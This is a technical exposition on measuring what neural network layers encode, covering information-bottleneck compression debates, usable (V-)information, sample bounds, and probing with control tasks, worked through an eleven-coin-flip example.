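The label Y takes one of its two values three times in four, so its entropy is 0.81 bits. At the end, the unit distinguishes the two labels and almost nothing else, which is the kind of compression that would support recovery.

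The result depends on the noise. If σ is large enough, the three inputs with the same label are never distinguishable. I(X;T) then only rises as the activations for the two labels move apart, although the unit ends up with the same two clusters.

#### The original network with noise

Goldfeld and colleagues next added noise with σ = 0.005 to Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's network. I(X;T) rose and then fell in the deeper layers, and the network reached 97% test accuracy. In the fifth layer, which has three units, the activations spread out until about epoch 80 and then formed clusters. The units later saturated, which pushed the clusters into opposite corners of a cube, and I(X;T) fell further.

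They repeated the experiment with a penalty that keeps the rows of each weight matrix close to perpendicular and of unit length. This kept most units from saturating. No tight clusters formed, and compression disappeared apart from small fluctuations at the start. Accuracy was 98%, and the loss on test inputs never rose. In the first network, that loss began rising around epoch 3,200, while two layers were still compressing. They concluded that compression may not cause good generalisation.

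Clustering can also occur without saturation. A version of the network with no nonlinearity, which reached 89% accuracy, also compressed its inputs, because it projected them onto fewer dimensions, where they formed clusters. ReLU networks showed almost no compression. Many of their activations gathered at zero, but the positive ones kept spreading.

In all of these networks, H(Bin(T)) rose and fell with I(X;T), although the values differed. This supports Goldfeld and colleagues' main conclusion that the earlier experiments had tracked how tightly activations cluster, mostly by class.

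The binned measure missed clustering in a larger, noiseless network trained on handwritten digits. Even with two bins per unit, H(Bin(T)) stayed near ln 10,000, or 9.2 nats, in every layer throughout training, so almost every one of the 10,000 images had its own cell. Yet after one epoch, activations in the last two layers were clearly closer together for images of the same digit than for images of different digits. In the third layer, the binned entropy of most individual units also fell gradually during training.

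### Better bins, exact counts and compressed data

In *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019) objected to how Saxe and colleagues binned activations in ReLU networks. Saxe and colleagues used one range for all layers and epochs, set by the largest activation seen during training. The largest activation can differ a hundredfold between layers and epochs, so in some cases all of a layer's values fall into the lowest bin. Chelombiev and colleagues instead chose new bins for each layer and epoch, so that each bin contained the same number of distinct activation values.

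With these bins, some ReLU networks compressed, some only fitted, and some did neither, though they differed only in their random initial weights. Networks with some other activation functions that do not saturate at both ends, such as ELU and Swish, also compressed on average. A penalty on large weights increased compression in ReLU networks. Compression correlated with accuracy only in the output layer.

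Adaptive bins solve the problem of scale, but they can hide clustering. In a layer with one unit and no repeated outputs, adaptive binning puts the same number of samples in every bin, so the entropy would be constant even if the outputs formed two tight clusters.

Lorenzen and colleagues avoided choosing bins by making the network itself discrete. During training, they rounded each unit's output to one of 256 values before passing it on. I(X;T) is then finite, and in the 12-bit task they could calculate it exactly from counts over all 4,096 inputs. Over 50 runs, the output layer fitted and then compressed with both tanh and ReLU. With tanh, the last hidden layer also compressed, while the earlier ones kept almost all the information throughout. With ReLU, no hidden layer showed a compression phase.

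On handwritten digits, a ReLU network that narrowed to two units showed small compression phases and reached about 90% accuracy. Wider networks exceeded 95%, but their I(X;T) stayed at its maximum. Rounding the 12-bit network to 16 values instead of 256 made its curves resemble the binned ones, but the network fitted the data less well. Lorenzen and colleagues took this as a sign that coarse binning leaves out information that the network needs.

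In *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (2023), Butakov, Tolmachev and colleagues studied a convolutional network with a little noise in every layer. They reduced both the digit images and the activations to four numbers before estimating mutual information. They found no clear large-scale compression phase, as I(X;T) rose and fell several times in a pattern that differed between layers. The first fall coincided with a faster drop in the training loss.

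Their method could miss the variable a designer cares about if the layer stores it in low-variance directions. They kept only the four directions of greatest variance in the activations, and they prove that this kind of reduction can lose any amount of mutual information.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has made the link between clustering and compression more precise. Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, consider the layer before the output. They rescale its activations so that the longest vector has length 1, then add normal noise with standard deviation σ. In a noisy layer, I(X;T) − I(T;Y) equals I(X;T|Y), the information T holds about the input beyond its class. They prove that

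I(X;T|Y) ≤ V / (2σ²) nats,

where V is the average squared distance between an activation vector and the mean for its class.

The proof bounds I(X;T|Y), which is the average divergence between the distribution of T for one input and its distribution for the whole class. Replacing the class distribution with a single normal distribution around the class mean can only increase this average. The divergence between two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ is the squared distance between their centres divided by 2σ². The bound is therefore 0.5 nats if activations typically lie one σ from their class mean, and 0.005 nats if they typically lie a tenth of that distance away.

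Late in training, activations for the same class often converge on their mean, a process called neural collapse. Sakamoto and Sato prove that, under weight decay (a penalty on large weights), this can happen long after the network fits its training data, which would account for a late compression phase. But the classes are those of the training labels, so if the designer trains a network on the majority while looking for the number of heads, collapse would remove that number from the activations.

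Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, replace I(X;T) with a quantity based on synergy, the information that features provide only in combination. Their measure shows a compression phase for all five activation functions they tested, while the standard measure shows one only for tanh. They still rely on binning, and a fall in their quantity does not show whether I(X;T) falls.

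The most careful measurements so far come from networks whose hidden units output only 0 or 1. Nothnagel and Geiger (2026) trained 375 of them for *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*. I(X;T) is finite in such networks, but an estimate from N samples cannot exceed log₂ N, so a small sample can underestimate it, and in wide layers the estimate levels off at that limit. They conclude that 10,000 images are enough for a layer of about ten binary units. By the same standard, a layer of eight 8-bit units would need about 10^35 samples, so they consider the estimates of Lorenzen and colleagues unreliable. That objection applies to the handwritten digits but not to the 12-bit task, where the 4,096 inputs are the whole distribution and counting them gives the exact value.

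Compression was common in the binary networks, and in most experiments I(X;T) ended at least 25% below its peak. In one network that classified digits with 96.8% accuracy, I(X;T) in a layer of ten units ended just above log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. Nothnagel and Geiger infer that the layer had mostly collapsed to ten of its 1,024 possible patterns, one for each digit, which is close to what a designer would want.

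Compression was not consistently associated with higher accuracy on held-out data. The rank correlation between the final I(X;T) and accuracy ranged from −0.76 to 0.86 across architectures and datasets, where a negative value means that more compression went with higher accuracy. Nothnagel and Geiger suggest that a layer can compress by dropping irrelevant details or by losing information the task requires, as in a network that underfits.

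Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, looked for the two phases in language models by following three sizes of OLMo2 through training. In the models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, information about both the preceding and the following text first rose, and information about the preceding text then slowly fell. The model with 1 billion parameters completed the first phase but did not compress much afterwards. In the Pythia family, by contrast, the smaller model, with 1.4 billion parameters, compressed, while the larger one, with 6.9 billion, was still expanding. Conklin and colleagues suggest that the larger Pythia model had seen too little text.

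Their estimator measures how activations spread over directions. It scales each activation vector to length 1, compares it with 100 random directions, and assigns it partly to each, with more weight on the closer ones. It then compares the entropy of the average assignment with the entropy for each token, or each sequence of up to four tokens. The estimate cannot exceed log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits. Because standard language models almost never give two prompts the same activations, the true information about the prompt does not fall. The result is better evidence that activations for different tokens become more similar in direction than that information is lost.

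Conklin and colleagues estimate entropy to compare models on the same text, and do not claim to measure its true value. Across 47 models, the ratio of information about the following text to information about the preceding text correlated with benchmark performance at 0.52.

Other researchers have stopped measuring Shannon information. In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) measure how much of the variation in a layer's own input a linear decoder can reconstruct from its output. In seven of nine image classifiers, this share fell from about 100% in the first layer to between 10% and 40% in the last, counting only layers whose filters cover more than one pixel. Compared with random layers of the same shape, trained layers had a higher share in some networks and a lower share in others.

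The dispute has therefore narrowed. Researchers who have analysed the problem agree that the true I(X;T) does not fall in deterministic networks with injective activation functions. Clustering is common, but it varies with the activation function, initial weights, network size and penalty on large weights. Researchers have found no consistent link between clustering and generalisation.

### What a compression curve can show about recovery

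Suppose a tanh unit learns the majority of the eleven flips, and its weights all end up within 1% of 2. As explained earlier, the true I(X;T) almost certainly stays at 11 bits. With 30 bins, however, every sequence with a majority of heads falls into the top bin and every other sequence into the bottom one. If the initial weights were random with a standard deviation of 0.3, the binned I(X;T) would typically start between 4 and 5 bits and end at exactly 1 bit. The bins would then correspond one-to-one with the majority, like the output of the threshold unit.

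The curve is evidence that the unit has isolated the majority if values within a bin cannot be distinguished. Whether the next layer can distinguish them depends on the network. If noise or rounding is part of the network's own computation, it limits the information available to every later layer, and I(X;T) measures what remains. If the experimenter chose the bins or the noise, the curve supports recovery only on the assumption that finer differences do not affect the network's output. An experimenter can test this by replacing each activation with the centre of its bin and running the remaining layers. If the outputs change substantially, the bins are too coarse.

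A fall in I(X;T) supports recovery only if I(T;Y), measured at the same resolution, stays close to H(Y). A unit that computed the parity would also end at 1 bit, and a layer that discarded Y along with everything else would show an even larger fall.

A flat I(X;T) curve is not evidence against recovery. For the sorted code, I(X;T) stays at 11 bits even though the first bit isolates Y. Measuring units separately would reveal this, as it revealed the falling entropies in Goldfeld and colleagues' digit network. Too much noise can also hide compression, as in their four-input example, so experimenters should compute the curve at several resolutions.

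When the resolution is justified, the gap between the two scores measures how much other information the layer contains. If a layer learned the number of heads instead of the majority, I(X;T) would settle at 2.78 bits and I(T;Y) at 1 bit. From the gap of 1.78 bits, the designer could infer that the layer distinguishes more than the majority, but not that the extra information is the size of the lead.

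## Usable information: what a limited decoder can extract

I(T;Y) and I(X;T) describe what an observer with unlimited computing power could learn from a layer. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) instead defines V-information, or usable information, as how much T improves the prediction of Y for an observer who may use only decoders from a chosen set V.

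### The definition

Given activations t, a decoder f returns a probability distribution f[t] over the values of Y. It assigns probability f[t](y) to the value y, or probability density if Y is continuous. A decoder must also return a distribution when it receives no activations, and ∅ denotes this empty input.

V can be any set of such decoders that satisfies a condition called optional ignorance. If a decoder in V outputs a distribution P for some input, V must also contain one that outputs P for every input, including ∅. An observer can therefore always choose to ignore the activations. Xu and colleagues call a set that meets this condition a predictive family.

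A decoder's loss on one example is −log₂ f[t](y). This is 0 bits if the decoder gave the true value a probability of 1, and 1 bit if it gave it a probability of one half. The V-entropy of Y is the lowest average loss without the activations, and the conditional V-entropy is the lowest average loss with them:

H_V(Y) = inf over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[∅](y)

H_V(Y|T) = inf over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[t](y)

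Here "inf", short for infimum, means the lowest value that decoders in V can reach or get arbitrarily close to. V-information is the difference:

I_V(T→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|T).

Suppose the report T gives the result of a fair coin flip Y correctly 90% of the time, and V contains every constant decoder plus one that assigns 99% probability to the reported result. That decoder is overconfident, and its average loss is 0.68 bits. The V-entropy of Y is 1 bit, so the usable information is 0.32 bits, although the mutual information is 0.53 bits.

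### Shannon information and R-squared as special cases

If V contains every possible decoder, V-information equals mutual information. A decoder's average loss is its cross-entropy C, which is lowest, at H(Y|T), when the decoder outputs the true probabilities of Y given T. An unrestricted V includes that decoder, so H_V(Y|T) = H(Y|T). For the same reason, H_V(Y) = H(Y).

For a numerical Y, suppose that each decoder predicts a normal distribution with a fixed variance of ½, centred on a linear function of t. With no input, the centre is any constant. The loss in nats is then the squared error plus a constant, ½ ln π, which cancels in the subtraction. The lowest average squared error without T is the variance of Y, and the lowest with T is the variance that linear regression leaves unexplained. The difference is

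I_V(T→Y) = R² × Var(Y),

where R² is the share of variance that the regression explains. *When Does Text Inform?* (2026) divides by the variance and uses R² itself to measure how much text adds to forecasts of a time series. It notes that the score depends on the chosen embedding by construction.

The unnormalised score also depends on the units of Y. Suppose Y is a temperature with a standard deviation of 5 degrees Celsius, and a linear regression on T explains half of its variance. The usable information is 12.5 nats if Y is measured in Celsius and 40.5 nats if it is measured in Fahrenheit. If T and Y are jointly normal, their mutual information is 0.35 nats, so usable information can exceed mutual information.

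The excess comes from a poor baseline. *Understanding Rate-Distortion Performance in Distributed Transformer Inference* (2026), which is about compressing activations, defines the V-entropy gap as V-entropy minus Shannon entropy. It is the extra cost of having only the models in V. Writing G for this gap,

I_V(T→Y) = I(T;Y) + G(Y) − G(Y|T).

In the temperature example, G(Y) is large because a normal distribution with a variance of ½ describes the temperatures very badly. If we also fit the decoders' variance, the score becomes −½ ln(1 − R²), which is 0.35 nats whatever unit the temperatures are in.

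When V contains a decoder that gives the exact distribution of Y without any input, G(Y) is zero and usable information cannot exceed I(T;Y). This condition is met when Y has finitely many values and the classifiers in V can output any set of class probabilities without using T. Enlarging V then cannot lower usable information. Otherwise, a larger V can lower both V-entropies, so their difference can rise or fall.

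### Why the score is never negative

Optional ignorance guarantees that V-information is at least zero. For every decoder f in V, which outputs some distribution f[∅] without input, V also contains a decoder that outputs f[∅] for every t and so has the same average loss as f without input. The best decoder that receives T therefore does at least as well as the best one that does not, so H_V(Y|T) ≤ H_V(Y).

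If T and Y are independent, V-information is zero. For any decoder f in V and any value t, f[t] is a distribution P. Because Y is independent of T, the average loss at that t is the loss of predicting P every time. Some decoder in V outputs P without input, so this loss is at least H_V(Y). This holds at every t, so the average loss over T is also at least H_V(Y). Therefore H_V(Y|T) ≥ H_V(Y), and with the previous inequality the two are equal.

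Both properties can fail without the condition. Suppose Y is always 1, T is noise with mean zero, and the linear decoders above have no intercept. Their best prediction from T is 0, with a squared error of 1, while a constant prediction of 1 has no error, so the score is −1 nat. The score can also be positive when T carries no information. Suppose Y is a coin that lands heads nine times in ten and T is constant. If the only decoder in V predicts 50/50 without input and 90/10 given T, the score is 0.53 bits.

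Zero usable information does not imply independence. In the earlier example where Y is T squared, linear decoders extract no usable information, although the mutual information is 0.92 bits.

### How processing can raise usable information

In an example from Xu and colleagues, X is a message encrypted with RSA, a cipher whose encryption key is public, and Y is the message's topic. X has the same mutual information with Y as the plain text does. But if V is a set of ordinary language-processing models, none of which can break the cipher, then X has almost no usable information about Y, while the decrypted text D(X) has plenty.

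This is consistent with the data processing inequality, which is a theorem about mutual information, because decryption leaves I(X;Y) unchanged. *Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024) explains that processing creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable.

Any decoder f that reads D(X) gives a decoder that reads X, by running D first and then f. An unrestricted V contains this combined decoder, so D(X) cannot offer more than X, as the inequality states. The same argument works for a restricted V that contains "D, then f" whenever it contains f. For example, if D is a linear map, running D and then logistic regression is still logistic regression, which applies a weighted sum and converts it to a probability. A layer that only multiplies its input by a matrix therefore cannot raise what logistic regression can extract. The argument fails when V cannot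 carry out D, as with decryption, and V-information can then depart from the inequality. It can also fail for a layer with a nonlinear activation function.

Xu and colleagues also compared the frames of short videos in which two handwritten digits move according to fixed rules. They say every pair of frames has the same mutual information, so mutual information cannot show which frames are close in time. They took V to be PixelCNN++, a neural network that predicts an image pixel by pixel. The usable information was enough to recover the order of frames fewer than nine steps apart, although it varied irregularly because the network tended to overfit.

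### The direction matters

Mutual information is symmetric, but I_V(T→Y) and I_V(Y→T) generally differ. They require different decoder families, since one must output distributions over Y and the other over T.

With the eleven coin flips, logistic regression can predict the majority perfectly, so the usable information from flips to majority is 1 bit. In the reverse direction, if each decoder sees the majority and gives a separate probability for each flip, the usable information is 0.49 bits, the sum of the 0.044 bits of mutual information each flip has with the majority. The mutual information between the full set of flips and the majority is 1 bit in both directions.

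Cryptography gives more extreme cases. Xu and colleagues conclude that I_V(X→h(X)) is much greater than I_V(h(X)→X) if h is a one-way function, as in the earlier example of modular exponentiation, and V contains everything that a computer can calculate in a feasible time. This conclusion requires decoders to write out their probabilities, for example one binary digit at a time. Otherwise, if h is a permutation, a decoder that sees h(x) could answer "whichever number h maps to this value". That answer gives the true x a probability of 1, and anyone can check this by computing h, although nobody has found x. This problem does not arise for a yes-or-no Y, because writing out its distribution takes a single number.

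A test for recovery should measure usable information from T to Y. Usable information from Y to T measures how much of the layer a decoder can predict from Y, which is closer to testing whether H(T|Y) is zero.

### The eleven flips and logistic regression

Let V be logistic regression, with heads coded as +1 and tails as −1. Given activations t, a decoder with weights w and intercept b assigns heads (or "odd", for the parity) the probability σ(w·t + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). Setting w to zero gives the same probability for every t, so V satisfies optional ignorance.

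For the majority, the decoder can give every flip the same weight c and set b to zero. Since eleven is odd, the sum of the flips is at least 1 in absolute value, so the loss on any sequence is at most log₂(1 + e^−c). This bound is about 0.01 bits at c = 5 and approaches zero as c grows. No finite weights make the loss exactly zero, which is why the definition uses an infimum. The infimum is zero, so the usable information is 1 bit.

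For the parity, the best weights are all zero. The average loss of a logistic regression is a convex function of its weights and intercept, so any point where its gradient is zero is a minimum. At w = 0 and b = 0, the predicted probability is always one half. The gradient component for each weight is then proportional to the covariance between that flip and the parity, which is zero because a single flip carries no information about the parity. The component for the intercept is zero because odd and even are equally likely. The lowest loss is therefore 1 bit, the same as without the flips, so the usable information is zero.

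This argument covers any yes-or-no variable and any layer: logistic regression extracts something exactly when at least one activation is correlated with Y.

Scrambling the flips with a random permutation leaves small accidental correlations. Each of the eleven scrambled bits typically has a correlation r of about 1/√2047, or 0.022, with the majority. The bits are uncorrelated with one another, so each adds about r²/2 nats, for a total of about 11/(2 × 2047) nats, or 0.004 bits. The calculation covers all 2,048 codes, so this is the true value for a typical permutation, not a sampling error. Scrambling also raises the figure for parity from exactly zero to about 0.004 bits.

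A layer can make the parity usable by computing it. If one unit outputs the parity, logistic regression needs only a large weight on that unit to score 1 bit. The parity can also be spread across several units. Suppose a layer has eleven threshold units, and the k-th outputs 1 if there are at least k heads and 0 otherwise. The first unit minus the second, plus the third, and so on to the eleventh, equals 1 when the number of heads is odd and 0 when it is even. Logistic regression can compute this alternating sum, so it again extracts the full bit.

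In every row of the table, I(T;Y) is 1 bit for both variables.

| Activations T | Usable for the majority | Usable for the parity |
|---|---|---|
| Original flips | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Scrambled code | about 0.004 bits | about 0.004 bits |
| Number of heads, in one unit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Number of heads, in eleven threshold units | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Original flips and a parity unit | 1 bit | 1 bit |

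Each of the two encodings of the number of heads can be computed from the other, so both have 2.78 bits of mutual information with the flips. Replacing the flips with the threshold units discards 8.2 bits of information about the input but raises the usable information about the parity from 0 to 1 bit.

### What a sample guarantees

An experimenter with N recorded pairs can estimate V-information by finding the decoders in V with the lowest average loss on those pairs, with and without T, and subtracting. Xu and colleagues proved a bound on the error of this estimate, Î_V. Suppose that ln f[t](y) lies between −B and B for every decoder, every t and every y. Then for any δ below one half, with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

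|I_V − Î_V| ≤ 4R + 2B √(2 ln(1/δ) / N).

R is the Rademacher complexity of V's log-probabilities, a measure of how well the family can fit noise. Each sample gets a random sign, +1 or −1. A decoder's score is found by multiplying each value of ln f[t](y) by its sample's sign, averaging over the samples, and taking the absolute value. R is the highest score among decoders in V, averaged over many random draws of signs and samples. For many common families, R shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

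The proof bounds the largest gap, over all decoders in V, between average loss on the sample and true average loss. Replacing one data point changes any decoder's average loss on the sample by at most 2B/N, so this largest gap is rarely far above its mean, which is at most 2R. Applying the bound to each of the two V-entropies and adding the results gives the theorem.

The condition on B excludes ordinary logistic regression, because a decoder with unlimited weights can give the true value a probability arbitrarily close to zero, and no B is large enough. For the eleven flips, suppose the weights and intercept together form a vector of length at most √11, just long enough to give every flip a weight of 1, and add the constant decoders that optional ignorance requires. The usable information about the majority falls from 1 bit to 0.77 because the limit makes the decoders less confident. B is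 now 11.5 nats. With 10,000 samples and δ of 0.01, the second term of the bound is 0.70 nats, more than the 0.69 nats of entropy in Y, so the guarantee is empty. It becomes useful with several million samples.

For linear decoders with Gaussian noise, Xu and colleagues derive a version of the bound that depends on the maximum lengths of the vectors t and y and has no separate term for the number of units. But wide layers usually have long activation vectors. If d units each have activations of about 1, the length of t is about √d, and the bound grows roughly in proportion to d.

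Such bounds cover the worst case, and much smaller samples can be enough. In one simulation, Xu and colleagues tried to reconstruct the dependencies among 20 ten-dimensional variables. About 100 samples were enough with Gaussian decoders, while estimators of mutual information, including MINE and NWJ, made more mistakes.

The theorem does not guarantee that training will find the best decoder in V. For logistic regression the loss is convex, so gradient descent approaches the best weights. Training a neural network may not find the best weights, so a low score may mean only that training went badly. Nor does the theorem guarantee that V contains a good decoder. Logistic regression on the original flips, for example, gives a precise estimate of zero for the parity, even though the flips determine it.

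### Upward bias

Ghosh and Motani (2025) point out in *Ordered V-information Growth* that the estimate Î_V tends to be too high when T is continuous and Y is discrete, even if V contains only shallow networks. Suppose T is 1,000 activations of pure noise and Y is a fair coin flip. With 1,500 samples, a 1965 theorem by Thomas Cover implies that some linear rule will almost certainly separate the heads from the tails. Logistic regression then has nearly zero loss on the sample, so the estimate is about 1 bit. With 100,000 samples, the estimate falls to about 0.007 bits.

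Ghosh and Motani subtract the estimate for independent pairs from the estimate for real pairs. This turns the shuffling test from the section on estimation into a correction. In the noise example, both estimates are 1 bit, so the corrected score is zero, as it should be. But if one of the 1,000 activations were equal to Y, both estimates would still be 1 bit, and the corrected score would be zero even though the activations contain 1 bit of information about Y.

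To avoid this, they repeat the calculation for increasingly complex decoder families and take the highest corrected score. They prove that the resulting estimate has stronger convergence properties than Î_V. Decoders that read only one activation at a time would score 1 bit on the real pairs and less than 0.01 bits on the independent ones, so the correction would barely reduce the score on the real pairs.

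Many researchers instead score the fitted decoder on fresh samples, as in the section on estimation. If H_V(Y) is known, fitting error can then only lower the estimate. The result is nearly the same number as H(Y) − C, a variational lower bound on mutual information. That bound approximates I(T;Y), whereas here the target is V-information itself. Random variation in the held-out sample can still push the estimate slightly above or below a true value of zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat anything below 0.01 bits as zero, a threshold the scrambled majority would not reach.

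### Scores for single examples and pairs of networks

*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) extends the measure to single examples. The pointwise V-information of an example is log₂ of the probability that the best decoder with T gives to the true value, minus log₂ of the probability that the best decoder without T gives to it. For the coin report, with V unrestricted, a correct report scores 0.85 bits and a wrong one −2.32 bits, and the average is 0.53 bits. In the experiment, the designer could use such scores to find the inputs for which a layer makes Y readable.

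Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, applied pointwise scores to more than six million product listings on the online marketplace Etsy. They measured how much information a fine-tuned language model could extract from a listing's text about an AI agent's decision on the product. This amount rose by 0.143 bits after the release of ChatGPT, over 40% of the largest possible increase. A study with human readers found little or no change in the information people could use. Frey and Ethayarajh caution that such estimates assume that training found the best model and that training and test data share a distribution.

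Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, use V to compare two networks. In stitching, an experimenter trains a small map that feeds one network's activations into the later layers of another. Almudévar and Ortega prove that any extra loss after stitching equals the usable information about Y that the second network's activations add to the first's, for decoders made from the allowed maps and those later layers. Two layers count as similar only if stitching works in both directions.

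Whether two representations are equivalent depends on the decoder family V. The original flips and the eleven threshold units both determine the parity, so they are equivalent with respect to it when V is unrestricted. When V is logistic regression, their usable information about the parity differs by one bit. Almudévar and Ortega report that standard measures of similarity between networks behave like estimates of usable information, each with its own implicit V.

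### Criticisms

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that V-information lacks the additive rules of Shannon's theory, such as H(X,Y) = H(X) + H(Y|X). With the decoders used above, describing the eleven flips and then their majority takes 11 + 0 = 11 bits, but describing the majority first takes 1 + 10.5 = 11.5 bits. A designer therefore cannot assume that usable information about several variables will add up. Xu and colleagues suggest that the rules might hold for a mathematically simple V, such as all functions computable in polynomial time.

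Another criticism is that V-information ignores how much data the observer has. If V includes lookup tables, the scrambled flips have 1 bit of usable information about the majority, however few examples the observer has seen. Pimentel and Cotterell raise this objection to argue for their Bayesian measure. They prove that, under standard conditions, the Bayesian agent's score approaches the V-information as the data grow, where V is the set of decoders that the agent's prior allows. V-information therefore describes an observer who has unlimited examples but can use only the decoders in V.

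Finzi and colleagues propose a measure, "epiplexity", that does not require a variable Y. It is the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from a dataset, excluding what looks random to that observer. A rough estimate is the area between a model's training loss curve and its final loss. They stress that epiplexity does not show whether the structure is relevant to a particular task. It is useful for choosing training data, but it cannot show whether a network has recovered the variable a designer has in mind.

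V-information also measures what the best decoder in V can extract, but a system may use a different decoder. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (Wu, 2026) constructs two systems that each have 1 bit of usable information, but one is always right and the other is wrong half the time. The same can happen inside a network, as in the earlier example where the output copies the first of eleven stored flips. Logistic regression can extract the full bit about the majority from the layer, but the output matches the majority only 62.3% of the time.

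*From Source Reconstruction to Predictive State Preservation* (2026) deals with this by dividing a system's failures into three parts. In the terms used here, T may lack the information, the decoders in V may be unable to extract it, or the decoder in use may be worse than the best in V. The remedies are, in order, a more informative representation, a richer family, and better training or calibration. When the decoders receive only a summary U of the layer but are otherwise unrestricted, the second part equals I(Y;T|U), the information about Y that T adds once U is known. Decoders given only ten of the eleven flips lose 0.25 bits about the majority and the whole bit about the parity.

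The most common complaint about usable information is that it depends on an arbitrary choice of decoder family V. Xu and colleagues regard this as an advantage because it makes the assumption about the observer explicit. In one of their experiments, they trained representations of personal data to hide a sensitive attribute, such as gender or age, from one family of decoders. Those decoders did badly, but other families often extracted more. In one case a two-layer network predicted the attribute with a score of 0.857, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Near-zero usable information for one family therefore doesn't show that the variable is inaccessible to others, including the later layers of the network being studied.

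## How strong a decoder to allow and what to compare it with

Usable information depends on the decoder family V, which the experimenter has to choose. If V is very strong, the score becomes mutual information again. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, note that an expressive enough decoder with enough data can learn any task from a lossless representation. If V is very weak, it misses variables that the network stores in an unexpected form.

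Sometimes no family between these extremes is useful. Let V be logistic regression on all products of up to d of the eleven flips, with +1 for heads and −1 for tails. The product of all eleven flips is +1 exactly when the number of heads is odd, and every shorter product is uncorrelated with it. The usable information about the parity is therefore zero for every d up to 10, and 1 bit at d = 11. But at d = 11 there are 2,048 products, as many as there are sequences, so the weakest of these families that can decode the parity can also decode all 2^2048 yes-or-no functions of the flips.

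If a decoder can compute the parity from the raw flips, its success on a network's activations is not evidence that the network computed it. Choosing a weak decoder doesn't remove this problem. Logistic regression extracts the full bit about the majority from the raw flips, so it would get the same score on a layer that copied its input. The experimenter therefore needs a baseline as well as a limit on the decoder.

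### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang compare a decoder's accuracy on the real variable with its accuracy on random labels. They trained decoders to predict the part of speech of English words, with 45 possible tags, from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each distinct word and kept it wherever the word occurred. ELMo cannot have learned these tags, so a decoder has to memorise them word by word. They define

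selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

| Decoder | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear decoder was a tenth of a point more accurate than the linear one on the real task and more than twenty points more accurate on the random one. Shrinking its hidden layer made it more selective with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task, while dropout, the most popular way to restrain such decoders, did not reliably improve selectivity. ELMo's layers also ranked differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear decoder was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest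 that accuracy may be higher on the first layer simply because the word is easier to identify from it.

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, used control tasks in probing 25 language models and found that linear decoders were generally more selective than small nonlinear ones. For inflection, such as past tense or plural, linear accuracy in English stayed between about 90% and 100% at every layer, with selectivity between 0.4 and 0.6. For a word's base form, such as "walk" for "walked", accuracy was high in early layers but selectivity was close to zero. They infer that surface correlations explain most of that accuracy. But a word almost always has the same base form, so this task closely resembles the control, which gives each word a fixed label. Selectivity would therefore be low however well the layer encoded the word.

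The control has to match the shortcut a decoder might use. Shuffling labels example by example makes even a very strong decoder score at chance on new examples. A probe in *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) reached 48.75% accuracy on labels shuffled this way. This check can detect leakage between training and test data, but it does not measure the decoder's strength.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses more specific controls. Its probes predict whether patching a hidden state from a model's written reasoning (copying it into another run) will succeed. Success is more common at earlier positions, so a probe could do well by recognising the position alone. One control gives every state at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. Against the shuffled labels, all 50 main probes had positive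 selectivity, with means of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The score underlying selectivity is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction.

Pimentel and colleagues, who argue for the strongest decoder, object that control tasks do not resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag. The best decoder for such a task simply memorises the tags, so the task is a poor measure of how hard the real one is. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that prompts the language model reached 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real parts of speech. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although other experiments in the paper pointed the other way. Random labels also do not guarantee that the representation lacks the information, because if T identifies the word, it also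 determines the word's random tag.

Selectivity doesn't remove the need for a baseline either. Suppose we randomly label half of the 2,048 flip sequences 1 and the other half 0. As with the scrambled majority, a weighted vote of the raw flips will almost certainly match at most 64% of these labels. Logistic regression on the raw flips gets the actual majority right on every sequence, so its selectivity is almost certainly at least 36 points. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property. The raw flips do encode the majority, but no network produced them.

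### What a layer adds to a baseline

An experimenter can give the same decoders a baseline B, such as the raw input, and subtract its score from the layer's. Hewitt and colleagues point out that this can undervalue a layer. Suppose B holds ten of the eleven flips and the layer T holds the remaining one. Logistic regression gets 0.75 bits of usable information about the majority from B and 0.04 bits from T, so subtraction gives −0.71 bits, even though T supplies exactly what B lacks.

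Their alternative is conditional V-information, which gives the decoder B in both cases:

I_V(T→Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, T).

In the example this is 0.25 − 0 = 0.25 bits. To estimate it, the experimenter trains one decoder on B and T together and another on B with zeros in place of T.

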